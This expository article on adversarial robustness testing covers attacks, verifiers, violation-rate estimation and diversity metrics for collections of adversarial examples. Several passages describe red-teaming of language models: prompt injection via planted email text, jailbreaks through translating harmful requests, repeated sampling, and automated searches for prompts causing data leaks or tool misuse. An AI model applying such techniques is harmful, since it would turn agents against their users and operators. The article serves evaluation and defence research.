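# Collecting many adversarial examples in robustness testing: coverage, variance and cost

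## What does the first adversarial example prove?

Adversarial robustness testing takes an input that a machine-learning system handles correctly and searches for a small, or otherwise permitted, change that makes the system fail. The best-known subjects are image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. For example, someone alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a classifier that had labelled it "cat" now labels it "truck". The altered photograph is an adversarial example. Researchers run similar tests on small neural networks that control machines, and on chatbots and AI agents built from language models, where the altered input is text.

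Most robustness tests stop once they find one adversarial example. Some go on to collect many from around the same starting point. This takes more computation, and whether it adds anything depends on how much the first example already proves.

### The region and the search

A tester has to fix in advance which changes to permit. For images the usual rule is a distance. Write the image as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour, and call the original x₀. The region is then a "norm ball" around x₀:

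B(x₀, ε) = { x in [0, 1]^d : ‖x − x₀‖_p ≤ ε }

Here ε is the largest permitted distance, and p determines how to measure it. With p = 2, it is ordinary straight-line distance. With p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single number, so every value may move by up to ε regardless of the others. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is p = ∞ and ε = 8/255, which lets each value move by up to eight brightness steps in either direction. Even with changes this small, the number of possible pictures has nearly 3,800 digits, because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values with 17 options for each. If the classifier gives x₀ its correct class c, an adversarial example is any x in the ball that it assigns to another class.

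An attack is a procedure that searches the region for one. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at the original image or at a random point near it. It computes how a small change to each value would affect the classifier's error, moves every value one step in the direction that raises the error, and puts the image back in the ball if the step has taken it outside. Then it repeats. For p = ∞ a single step is

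x_(k+1) = P( x_k + η · sign(∇L(x_k)) )

where L is the measure of error (the "loss"), ∇L its gradient, η the step size and P the return to the ball.

Testers run the attack on many images and usually report one of two figures. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the attack finds no adversarial example. Attack success rate (ASR) is, in most image work, the share of test images for which the attack finds an adversarial example. *Less is More*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, uses it in that sense. Both figures count images, so an image with one adversarial example in its ball counts the same as an image with billions.

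### Refuting and proving

Robustness at x₀ is a claim about every input in the ball. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the general form as "for all x in X, ψ(f(x))", where f is the network, X the region and ψ the property required of the output, such as "the class is c". The claim is false if any x in X violates ψ, so one such x, called a counterexample, refutes robustness on that region, however the tester found it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

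The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) applies this principle when tools disagree about a property. The tool that reports a violation has the burden of proof, and the organisers accept its answer if and only if it supplies a valid counterexample (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

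An attack that finds no adversarial example does not prove that none exists. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that became the standard robustness test for image classifiers, and ran it on dozens of classifiers that other researchers had published as robust. One of them labelled 93.52% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The first attack, a refined PGD, left its robust accuracy at 89.48%. Two of the other attacks brought it down to 0.00%, so every image had an adversarial example in its ball and the first attack had missed nearly all of them.

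One common cause of such misses is that the classifier is extremely confident, which makes the gradient of the usual loss so small that the computer rounds it to zero and PGD has no direction to move in. When Croce and Hein divided another classifier's outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, PGD began to find adversarial examples it had missed. Of the 49 deterministic classifiers in their main comparison, 13 had a measured robust accuracy more than ten percentage points below what their developers had reported, and 8 of those were more than thirty points below.

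A failed search proves robustness only if it was complete, meaning that it ruled out every input in the region. Programs that attempt this are called verifiers. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier as returning "true" if the property holds for every permitted input, and otherwise "false" with a counterexample. Because a verifier cannot try the inputs one at a time, it computes a conservative bound on the network's output across the region. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative one may be a false alarm because the bound is loose. After a negative bound, the verifier splits the problem in two, by whether a chosen neuron's input is positive or negative, and bounds each part more tightly.

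Fukuda and colleagues work through a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1. The first bound is −2.7, a false alarm. The two halves give −2.52 and −2.65, also false alarms. After the next round of splitting, bounds of 0.23 and 0.24 prove some parts safe, a bound of −0.75 leaves more splitting to do, and the part with a bound of −2 contains a real counterexample. The search ends there, with the −0.75 branch unresolved, because one counterexample is enough to disprove safety.

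*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) rejects using an ordinary attack to clear such a branch, because a failed attack gives no mathematical guarantee that the branch can be discarded. Obtaining a guarantee can take a lot of computation, however. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the problem is NP-complete for networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and a complete verifier may need exponentially many splits. If it runs out of time before finishing, robustness remains unproved.

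Even a finished proof usually concerns an idealised network with exact arithmetic. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give a small example of how rounding changes a function's behaviour. In exact arithmetic, x / (|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when x increases from 15 by about three millionths. They report that across a whole network such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many proofs. A counterexample is easier to trust because the tester can check it on the software that will run.

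### Stopping at the first success

If one counterexample settles the matter, a verifier can stop as soon as it finds one, and verifiers are designed to do so. The method of Fukuda and colleagues first examines the parts of the problem most likely to contain a counterexample so that it can stop sooner, and it ran up to 24.7 times faster than existing verifiers on CIFAR-10 problems. Entrants in VNN-COMP 2025 also had nothing to gain by continuing, since they received ten points for either a proof or a counterexample, nothing for a timeout, and nothing extra for a second counterexample. One entrant, the NNV tool from Vanderbilt University, can construct the complete set of counterexamples for a network, but in the competition it began with a quick search for a single one.

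As Melis and colleagues describe it, AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and stops testing an image once one of them breaks it. The first two are versions of PGD, the third looks for the nearest misclassified point, and the fourth alters random squares of the image and needs no gradients. On a classifier whose defence works by obscuring its gradients, Melis and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.643 after the first attack, 0.756 after the second and third, and 0.865 after the fourth. The test set had 1,000 images, so AutoAttack never ran the other three attacks on 643 of them. The random squares might have exposed the same weakness in those images or a quite different one, but the run didn't test this.

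Newer evaluations have made many other changes. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) builds its ensembles of attacks to fit a chosen number of queries to the model, and replaces the single ε with a curve of robustness against perturbation size. It still uses only one distance per image to draw that curve.

The best argument for stopping at the first adversarial example is that an attacker trying to get a doctored image past a filter needs only one. Once a tester has found one, the filter's owner can no longer promise that none exists, and finding a thousand more wouldn't change that. Croce and Hein's worst-case evaluation follows the same reasoning, counting an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Stopping also frees time to test other images, and robust accuracy is informative because it covers many images. Stopping is therefore a good way to check whether a claim of robustness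 is true.

### Regions made of text

For images, "region" has an exact meaning. Given x₀, p and ε, a few lines of code can check whether a candidate lies inside. Text has no equally natural distance, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewording can preserve it, so testers of language models describe the region by rules. In a test for prompt injection, where an AI agent reads planted text and obeys it as an instruction, the region might be every text that an outsider could put in the body of an email. Testers often don't write these rules down. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on behalf of its owner or evaluator, and finds that studies tend to leave unclear what they are measuring. It recommends that each study specify what counts as success, which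 harmful requests it draws on, and what the attacker may know and do. ASR in this literature usually means the share of attacks that a judge marks as successful, but the paper shows that its precise meaning shifts between studies and even within them.

The judge adds further uncertainty. A wrong image label is obvious on inspection, but a person or program has to decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and the reply refutes a claim of safety only if that decision is right. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and in 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the reply was. For one of the target models, 31 of 50 selected replies had merely translated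 the request back into English.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same input can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Testers therefore report ASR@k, the share of requests or scenarios on which an attack succeeds at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to the model Llama 2. With one reply per request, none counted as a success, but with 100 replies per request, the grading model marked at least one reply as a success for half of the requests. Testers cannot currently avoid this problem through complete verification. Manino and colleagues describe networks beyond a few million neurons as a challenge for verifiers, and large language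 models are far bigger. When testers find no successful attack on such a model, their search is still incomplete, so the strength of the evidence depends on how hard they tried.

### Two classifiers with the same verdict

Two hypothetical classifiers, A and B, label the same photograph correctly. Within the ball of allowed perturbations around it, A is wrong on 0.001% of the volume and B on 40%. PGD finds an adversarial example for each, perhaps within a second. Both therefore fail the test on this photograph, and each has one fewer image counted towards its robust accuracy.

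If random noise drawn uniformly from the ball is added to the photograph, A makes a mistake about once in 100,000 tries and B twice in five. For a camera with a noisy sensor, A is nearly flawless and B is useless. The worst-case argument is right that both are equally vulnerable to an attacker with full access to the network. But an attacker who can only guess at random will usually beat B by the second guess and will need around 100,000 guesses to beat A. So even for security, the verdict omits a difference that matters, unless every attacker is as well equipped as the tester.

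How much of the region fails is therefore the first thing a developer may still want to know. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, define local robustness as a quantity of this kind: the probability that an input drawn from the region gets the right label. Under even noise A scores 0.99999 and B scores 0.6. (The remainder is the violation rate.)

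It also matters where the failures lie. Huang and colleagues complain that many of the adversarial examples that attacks find are too unnatural to turn up in use, so a developer gains little by repairing them. A map of the safe and unsafe parts of the region would help, and some verifiers produce one. One such verifier is VERAPAK, the subject of *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026). It keeps dividing a region until it has labelled every part safe or unsafe, or until time runs out. Because a single adversarial point is enough to make a part unsafe, the map is only as fine as its smallest parts.

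A single adversarial example also can't show how many ways the system fails. B's 40% could be one large region where the system labels cats as dogs, or a dozen regions with different wrong labels and different causes. Counting failure modes requires a rule for when two examples are the same, and some measure of how varied a collection is.

This gap causes the most trouble after a repair. Suppose the developer retrains B on the one adversarial example and repeats the test, and B fails again. The result is the same whether the failing share dropped from 40% to 1% or the retraining corrected little beyond that one image. If B passes a test that searches with PGD, the failures may be gone, or the retraining may have flattened the gradients that PGD needs. A developer who had kept a few hundred varied adversarial examples from the first round could run them through the retrained network and count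 how many still work. That would not rule out new failures, but it would show whether the retraining fixed more than the one example it used.

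## How much of a region is adversarial?

The number that separates classifier A (0.001%) from classifier B (40%) is the violation rate, the fraction of the region's inputs that violate the property. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, set out the task of computing it for neural networks in general. An ordinary verifier decides whether a region X contains any violating input. In #DNN-Verification the program has to count all of them. (Computer scientists put "#" before a problem's name to mean its counting version.) If Γ is the set of violating inputs, the violation rate is

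VR = |Γ| / |X|

where the bars stand for the number of inputs in a set. To have a finite number to count, Marzari and colleagues round each input value to a fixed number of decimals, which turns the region into a grid of points. On a continuous region the same ratio compares two volumes.

### Counting exactly

The exact algorithm runs an ordinary verifier repeatedly. The verifier first searches the region for an input that violates the property. If there is none, the rate is 0%. Otherwise, the verifier searches for an input that satisfies the property, and if there is none, the rate is 100%. If the region contains both kinds, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the process on each half until every part is wholly safe or wholly unsafe. The rate is the total size of the unsafe parts divided by the size of the region.

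Marzari and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose output should never be negative. For the input (1, 0), the first layer computes 5 and −1, the ReLU neurons turn these into 5 and 0, and the final output is −5. A verifier would stop at this counterexample, which shows that the network can violate the property but not how often. The counting algorithm goes on to count the violations across the region. With values rounded to two decimals, each input has 101 possible values, so the region has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points, of which 8,951 (87.7%) violate the property.

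It matters that every point in the unsafe parts is adversarial. The maps that Davis and colleagues describe instead mark a part unsafe if it contains even one adversarial point, so the unsafe parts can make up a larger share of the region than the adversarial points do.

Exact counting is slow because it has to keep cutting the region along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, down to single grid points. With two input variables, the boundary is a curve that might pass through about a hundred points of a 101-by-101 grid. With five, it is a four-dimensional surface that could pass through a hundred million points at the same resolution.

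A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty. Counting violating inputs is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist, since anyone who knows the count knows whether it is zero. Marzari and colleagues prove that this counting problem, #DNN-Verification, is "#P-complete". The class #P contains the problems that ask how many solutions exist when any proposed solution is quick to check, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as any of them. Their proof shows that a network can reproduce a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", all of which must hold. If true is 1 and false is 0, then 1 − x computes "not x". One ReLU neuron computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), which is 1 if at least one of the three terms is true and 0 if none is. The last layer adds up the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only when every clause holds. If a violation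 is defined as reaching that total, each solution of the formula matches exactly one violating input. A fast program for counting violations would then also count the solutions of any such formula, and no known method does that quickly in every case.

### Bounding the rate with CountingProVe

For larger networks, Marzari and colleagues offer an approximate method called CountingProVe, which counts violations in one small part of the region and scales the result up. Violating inputs usually aren't spread evenly, so the method chooses where to cut the region to balance them between the parts.

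1. Try the exact count, with a time limit of a fraction of a second. If it finishes, go to step 4.
2. Sample the region at random to find some violating inputs, take their median along one dimension, and cut there, so that about half of them fall on each side.
3. Pick one side by a coin toss, discard the other, and return to step 1.
4. After s cuts, take the number n of violating inputs in the part that remains. Multiply it by 2^s to make up for the discarded halves and by 2^(−β) as a safety margin, and divide by the number of inputs in the original region.

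The method repeats this t times and keeps the lowest result as a lower bound on the violation rate. The argument that the bound is correct is short. Any given violating input survives one coin toss with probability 1/2 and all s tosses with probability 2^(−s). The expected value of n is therefore |Γ| · 2^(−s), and the expected value of the estimate V is

E[V] = 2^(s−β) · 2^(−s) · |Γ| / |X| = 2^(−β) · VR

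This holds wherever the cuts fall. Badly placed cuts make V vary more from run to run but leave its average unchanged.

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds *a* times its average with probability at most 1/*a*. The true rate is 2^β times the average of V, so a single run overestimates it with probability at most 2^(−β). With β = 0.02 this bound is 98.6%, which is too weak to be useful. But the lowest of t results is too high only if all t are too high, and because the runs are independent, the probability of that is at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2^(−7), or about 0.8%.

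To get an upper bound, the method counts safe inputs in the same way and subtracts the result from 100%. Each bound has a 0.8% risk of being wrong, so the guaranteed probability that both are right is 98.4%, slightly below the 99% that Marzari and colleagues state for the interval.

The user can trade time for precision. On a network with a true rate of 55.22%, five runs with β = 1.5 took 32 seconds and gave an interval from 19.39% to 84.35%, while 350 runs with β = 0.02 took 34 minutes and gave an interval from 54.13% to 57.5%. Most of the difference in width comes from the safety margin, because multiplying by 2^(−1.5) cuts every estimate to about a third.

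The table gives some of the timings that Marzari and colleagues report. The first three networks are small, with random weights and two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

| Network | Exact count | CountingProVe interval | Time for interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | 55.22%, after 196 minutes | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 minutes |
| 5 inputs | none after 24 hours | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 minutes |
| 10 inputs | none after 24 hours | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 minutes |
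| ACAS Xu 2.7 (5 inputs) | none after 24 hours | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 minutes |

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and its 45 networks are a standard test for verifiers. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft's positions and movements, scores five pieces of advice, and recommends the one with the lowest score. The property in the table requires that when the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score, which would make it the least recommended advice. The property fails for 34 of the 45 networks. For network 2.7, an ordinary verifier found one violating input in about eight seconds. CountingProVe took four hours to establish that between one input in 43 and one in 19 violates the property.

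Marzari and colleagues also express the lower bound as a count of 23,547 violating points, with values rounded to three decimals. That figure fits a grid of about a million points, or 1,001 values for each of two inputs. ACAS Xu has five inputs, and 1,001 values for each would make about 10^15 points, of which 2.35% is more than 20 trillion. Changing the grid can therefore make the count almost arbitrarily large or small. The rate is more stable once the grid is reasonably fine. Rounding to one decimal gave intervals about 65 percentage points wide, while three decimals narrowed them to 2.8 and five only to 2.2.

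An interval three points wide is good enough for rates like B's 40% but useless for rates like A's 0.001%. For ACAS Xu network 3.3, a verifier proved in 74 seconds that no input violates the property. CountingProVe ran for 245 minutes on the same network and only narrowed the rate to between 0% and 2.54%. Even if every input is safe, the safety margin of 2^(−0.02) lowers the average estimate of the safe share to 98.6%, so the upper bound on violations will typically be at least 1.4%.

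### Random sampling and rare failures

A much simpler method is to draw inputs at random from the region and measure the fraction that fail. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 13,000 samples give a 99% confidence interval as narrow as CountingProVe's for ACAS Xu 2.7, whatever the number of inputs. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, ran ten billion samples through a small network in about three minutes, so 13,000 should take well under a second. CountingProVe's guarantee is also only probabilistic, so for failure rates of a few per cent, its four hours of computation seem to offer no clear advantage over random sampling.

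Sampling works poorly when failures are rare. If the violation rate is p, the chance that N samples contain no failures is (1 − p)^N. For classifier A, 13,000 samples would miss every failure 88% of the time. Estimating p to within about 10% of its value takes around 100/p samples, which is ten million for A. A rate of one in a trillion requires 10^14 samples, which would take three weeks at the speed Webb and colleagues achieved.

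They tried to shorten this with multilevel splitting, a technique from the 1950s for estimating the probability of rare events. It needs a score s(x) that measures how close an input is to violating the property, with s(x) ≥ 0 meaning a violation. For an image classifier, the score can be the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the right one. The method starts with 10,000 random inputs, keeps the tenth with the highest scores, and sets a threshold at the lowest score among those. It copies the inputs it kept to bring the set back to 10,000, then moves each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the score below the threshold. It repeats this process on the new set, raising the threshold each time, until the threshold reaches zero.

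Each round keeps about a tenth of what remained after the previous one, so the estimated violation rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 and so on, times the fraction that passes in the last round. A rate of one in a trillion takes about twelve rounds, or about 120 million runs of the network instead of 100 trillion.

Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on a network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties. Verifiers had already shown that 172 of these had violations and 328 did not. Ten billion random samples found no violation for 8 of the 172, while splitting found violations for all of them and typically took about three seconds per property. Both methods correctly returned zero for the other 328. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where each estimate took five to fifteen minutes and agreed with random sampling wherever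 random sampling was feasible.

An estimate of zero does not prove that a region has no failures, because the method stops once its running estimate falls below a chosen limit and can miss anything rarer. The method also depends on the score rising as inputs get closer to a failure, so the score will not guide the copies to a small pocket of failures among inputs that score as very safe. If the copies take too few steps, they stay close to the inputs they came from and the estimate becomes biased.

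### Bounds that hold with certainty

A sampled estimate can be wrong by chance. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) avoids this by computing a guaranteed range for the violation rate, without requiring its exact value. The algorithm divides the region into boxes and computes conservative bounds on the network's output for each. It adds a box's probability to a "safe" total if the bounds prove the whole box safe, and to an "unsafe" total if they prove it all unsafe. It divides the undecided boxes further, starting with the most probable. The violation rate always lies between the unsafe total and the unsafe total plus the probability of the undecided boxes, so the algorithm can stop as soon as this range is narrow enough.

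The inputs may also follow any probability distribution, and #DNN-Verification is the special case in which all inputs are equally likely. In a robustness study of ACAS Xu, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

Splitting the input space works well with five inputs but poorly with thousands. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on neurons instead, as ordinary verifiers do. They tested whether networks keep the right output with at least 95% probability under small Gaussian input noise, allowing two minutes per problem. On ACAS Xu, the method of Boetius and colleagues settled 92% of problems and neuron splitting settled 48%. On networks for CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs with 3,072 values each, the method of Boetius and colleagues settled 7% and neuron splitting 57%. To save time, Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probability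 of each part by sampling, so in practice their answers are not certain, but the confidence is above 99.99% in nearly all cases.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, return to cutting up the inputs, but they use samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs to place the cuts along it. This leaves large boxes on either side. For nine ACAS Xu networks, they got guaranteed ranges 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide in 47 to 386 seconds, while a basic version that halves the longest side of each box failed to finish in two hours. These ranges are not comparable with CountingProVe's intervals, because Li and colleagues use bell-curve inputs and describe the property differently. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the ranges were between 8 and 65 points wide, and a range of 65 points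 gives very little information about the controller. They acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow very rapidly as inputs are added.

Some methods accept less certainty to answer more problems. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) combines a verifier's usual bounds with sampled estimates of each neuron's output range. The result holds only at a stated confidence, but the method answers some competition problems that the best exact verifiers leave unanswered.

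Language models are too large for any of these verifiers, so *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) uses statistical estimates instead. But text is harder to sample than images, because there is no natural way to draw evenly from "every email an outsider could write". A tester needs a generator, such as a program that rewords known attacks, and the resulting failure rate depends on the generator as much as on the model.

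### Confidence across perturbation sizes

A violation rate applies to one region and so to one value of ε. Sampling a ball of radius ε does not also cover the smaller balls inside it. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may change by at most ε, the share of the ball in which every value changes by less than half of ε is (1/2)^3072, or about 10^(−925), so random samples effectively never land there.

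Guo, Gong and colleagues, in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, propose a measure that covers all sizes up to ε, the adversarial hypervolume. For each size z, let F(z) be the lowest confidence in the correct class that any change of that size can produce. The hypervolume is the area under this curve:

AH = ∫₀^ε F(z) dz

They define confidence as 1 + log(q)/log(m), where q is the probability the classifier gives the correct class and m is the number of classes. Confidence is 1 when the classifier is certain of the correct class and 0 when q is 1/m, the same as an even guess. If q is below 1/m, some other class must have a higher probability, so the image is misclassified and they set F to 0. To compute the area, they run a PGD-type attack at ten evenly spaced perturbation sizes and add up ten strips, each as high as the confidence at the largest size it covers. With sizes rescaled to run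 from 0 to 1, a perfect classifier would score 1.

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, an undefended classifier had a hypervolume of 0.09, and the defended ones mostly had between 0.6 and 0.75. The ranking by hypervolume did not always match the ranking by robust accuracy. One defended classifier had a robust accuracy of 72.35% and a hypervolume of 0.70, while another had 60.27% and 0.75. Guo and colleagues suggest that some of the stronger classifiers are less confident throughout.

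One weakness of the measure is that rescaling a classifier's raw outputs changes its confidence, and therefore the hypervolume, without changing its set of adversarial examples. The measure also assumes that the attack finds the lowest confidence for every size of change. Guo and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks and left out AutoAttack's random-square attack, so a classifier that hides its gradients could score too well. Because F(z) records only the worst change of each size, A and B could have the same hypervolume, so the hypervolume cannot replace the violation rate.

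### Does volume matter to an attacker?

The share of random inputs that fail may have little to do with how easily an attack succeeds, because an attacker does not draw inputs at random. For example, a classifier might add up 3,072 pixel values, each with a weight of the same size, some positive and some negative, and change its decision when the sum falls by half the largest drop that the permitted changes can cause. An attacker who knows the weights can easily flip the decision by moving every value by ε in the harmful direction, which a single step of PGD does. Random noise pushes some values one way and some the other, so the effects mostly cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that noise flips the decision is at most e^(−3072/8) = e^(−384), which is less than 10^(−166).

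No amount of random sampling would find such a failure. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set multilevel splitting to treat any probability below e^(−250) as zero, so it would also have reported no violations here. They accept the objection and write that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are when there is an effective adversary.

Even without an attacker, the volume of an unsafe region can be a poor guide to how often a system will fail. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of agents to jump around a grid or steer a robot without a map, and measured what share of the input space made them act unsafely. The unsafe inputs were often concentrated in small areas that ordinary test runs were unlikely to reach, yet a few of them had a large effect on safety.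 A robot makes many decisions in a row, and its movements determine what it sees next, so it may enter an unsafe area far more often than the area's volume suggests. The unsafe areas also moved during training, so two versions of an agent could have the same share of unsafe inputs but fail in different situations.

The violation rate also counts every failure equally, regardless of severity. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) criticizes verifiers' safe-or-unsafe answers on the same grounds, since they don't distinguish actions near an obstacle that are only marginally unsafe from those that risk a serious accident.

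These objections rule out using a low rate as evidence of security, but the rate is still useful where failures happen by chance, as with sensor noise, if the tester draws inputs the way they will occur in use. A car manufacturer that cannot make its vision system perfect still has to know whether the failure probability is acceptably low, and a single adversarial example does not help with that. A high rate like B's is a problem against any attacker, since even random guesses soon succeed.

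The rate is also useful for comparing networks that all fail the yes-or-no test, or for following one network through training. Webb and colleagues measured it while training a classifier of handwritten digits to resist changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel. Robustness to changes of 0.2 also improved, but robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds of training. A developer could act on that information, but comparing rates covers only chance failures, so a developer worried about attackers would also have to run attacks on each version.

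For other purposes, a developer needs the violating inputs themselves. Marzari and colleagues suggest using the full set to block unsafe actions or to retrain the network. A developer who knows only that 5% of a region fails can't tell whether a thousand collected examples come from all over that 5% or from one small part of it.

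## How are the coverage and variance of adversarial examples measured?

The spread, or variance, of a collection of adversarial examples is how far the examples lie from one another. Coverage is how much of a specified set they reach, such as the failing part of a region or a list of known attack techniques. Papers often call either one "diversity", and *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) uses "diversity" and "coverage" as synonyms. But one can be high while the other is low, as four points in a square can show.

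### Mean pairwise distance

The most common measure of spread is the mean pairwise distance. For n examples x_1, …, x_n and a distance d, it is

d̄ = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ d(x_i, x_j)

where the sum runs over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

A hypothetical network takes two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and gives a wrong answer everywhere in this unit square. The square is divided into quarters, and each quarter counts as a separate failure mode. Set A has two adversarial examples at (0.05, 0.05) and two at (0.95, 0.95). Set B has one at the centre of each quarter.

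Each set has six pairs. In set A, two pairs coincide and the other four are 1.27 apart, so the mean distance is about 0.85. In set B, four pairs are 0.5 apart and two are 0.71 apart, so the mean is about 0.57. Set A has the larger spread, although it covers only two quarters and set B covers all four. The difference is even larger for variance in the strict statistical sense, which is half the mean squared distance between pairs and equals 0.54 for A and 0.17 for B.

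Adding more points doesn't fix this problem. Mironov and Prokhorenkova put 16 points in the square and found that mean distance is highest, at 0.91, when four points are stacked in each corner. An even four-by-four grid scores only 0.71. A search that maximises mean distance will therefore tend to collect extreme examples and leave the middle of the region empty. It may even collect duplicates instead of distinct examples. If one of the two points at (0.05, 0.05) in set A moves to (0.25, 0.25), the set has three distinct examples instead of two, but its mean distance falls from 0.85 to 0.80.

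The same disagreement occurs with real attacks. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, searched for prompts that made the language model GPT-OSS-20B misbehave in any of six categories, such as leaking data or misusing tools. Their search normally required minimum levels of diversity and coverage. Without the coverage minimum, it found 44 vulnerabilities with a diversity score of 0.78, but in only two categories. Without the diversity minimum, it found 39 vulnerabilities in four categories, with a diversity score of 0.42.

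### Choosing the distance

The obvious way to measure the distance between two images is to compare their pixel values. The p = ∞ distance, which often defines the region, is a poor choice because it depends only on the largest single difference. Two examples that differ by 2ε in one pixel value are as far apart as two that differ by 2ε in all 3,072. Straight-line distance (p = 2) distinguishes these cases, but it also rises when the examples differ only in noise that has no effect on the classifier.

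For text, testers usually run each example through an encoder, a model that turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between embeddings e_i and e_j is then the cosine distance

d(x_i, x_j) = 1 − (e_i · e_j) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e_j‖)

which is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, average it over all pairs of successful prompts to compare attacks on the language model GPT-5.2. EvoSynth, which evolves new attack methods, scored 0.820, and CipherChat, which puts requests into code, scored 0.055.

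A prompt's embedding reflects both the attacker's goal and the technique used to pursue it, so three prompts that use the same technique to request a bank transfer, a file deletion and a phishing email may look varied. To avoid this, *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study of prompt injections, replaces each attack's goal, and any names or account numbers belonging to it, with placeholders before computing the embeddings. One fixed template succeeded in 98 scenarios, and its mean pairwise distance with the goals masked was 0.00, as it should be for a single template.

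The choice of encoder also affects the measured distances. Damianakis and Psounis used one encoder instructed to represent a text's rhetorical strategy and another with no instruction. With the instructed encoder, their attacker, AUTOPI, had a slightly larger mean distance than a rival, PIMiner (0.47 against 0.45), but PIMiner's was larger with the uninstructed one. Some attacks also vary in ways that a text encoder can't detect. Wang and colleagues report near-zero diversity for JOOD, which attacks through images, but a distance between its text prompts wouldn't measure any variety in the images.

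Counting shared words takes less compute because it needs no encoder. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 − Self-BLEU, where Self-BLEU measures how many of the words in each prompt also appear in the others. However, replacing words with synonyms raises 1 − Self-BLEU even if the attack stays the same.

Embedding distances have a similar weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite earlier work in which attackers inflated these distances by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant prefixes. This matters most when a search tries to maximize the distance, because rewording an old attack may be easier than discovering a new one.

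### Determinants and the Vendi score

Two other measures of spread give less credit for duplicates. Both start from a table S of similarities, in which s_ij is 1 if examples i and j are identical and gets smaller as they become less alike. Geometric diversity is the determinant of this table:

G = det(S)

If the similarities are cosines between embeddings, G is the squared volume of the solid that the embeddings span after each is scaled to length 1. Two identical embeddings flatten the solid, so G is 0. For the points in the square, a suitable similarity is s_ij = e^(−d), where d is the distance between points i and j. G is then 0 for set A and about 0.19 for set B.

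This means that one identical pair among a thousand otherwise varied examples makes the determinant zero, so a tester has to remove duplicates first. With cosine similarity, the determinant is also zero whenever there are more examples than embedding dimensions.

The Vendi score is more forgiving. It uses the eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_n of S/n, which are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like shares of a total:

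VS = exp( −Σ λ_i ln λ_i )

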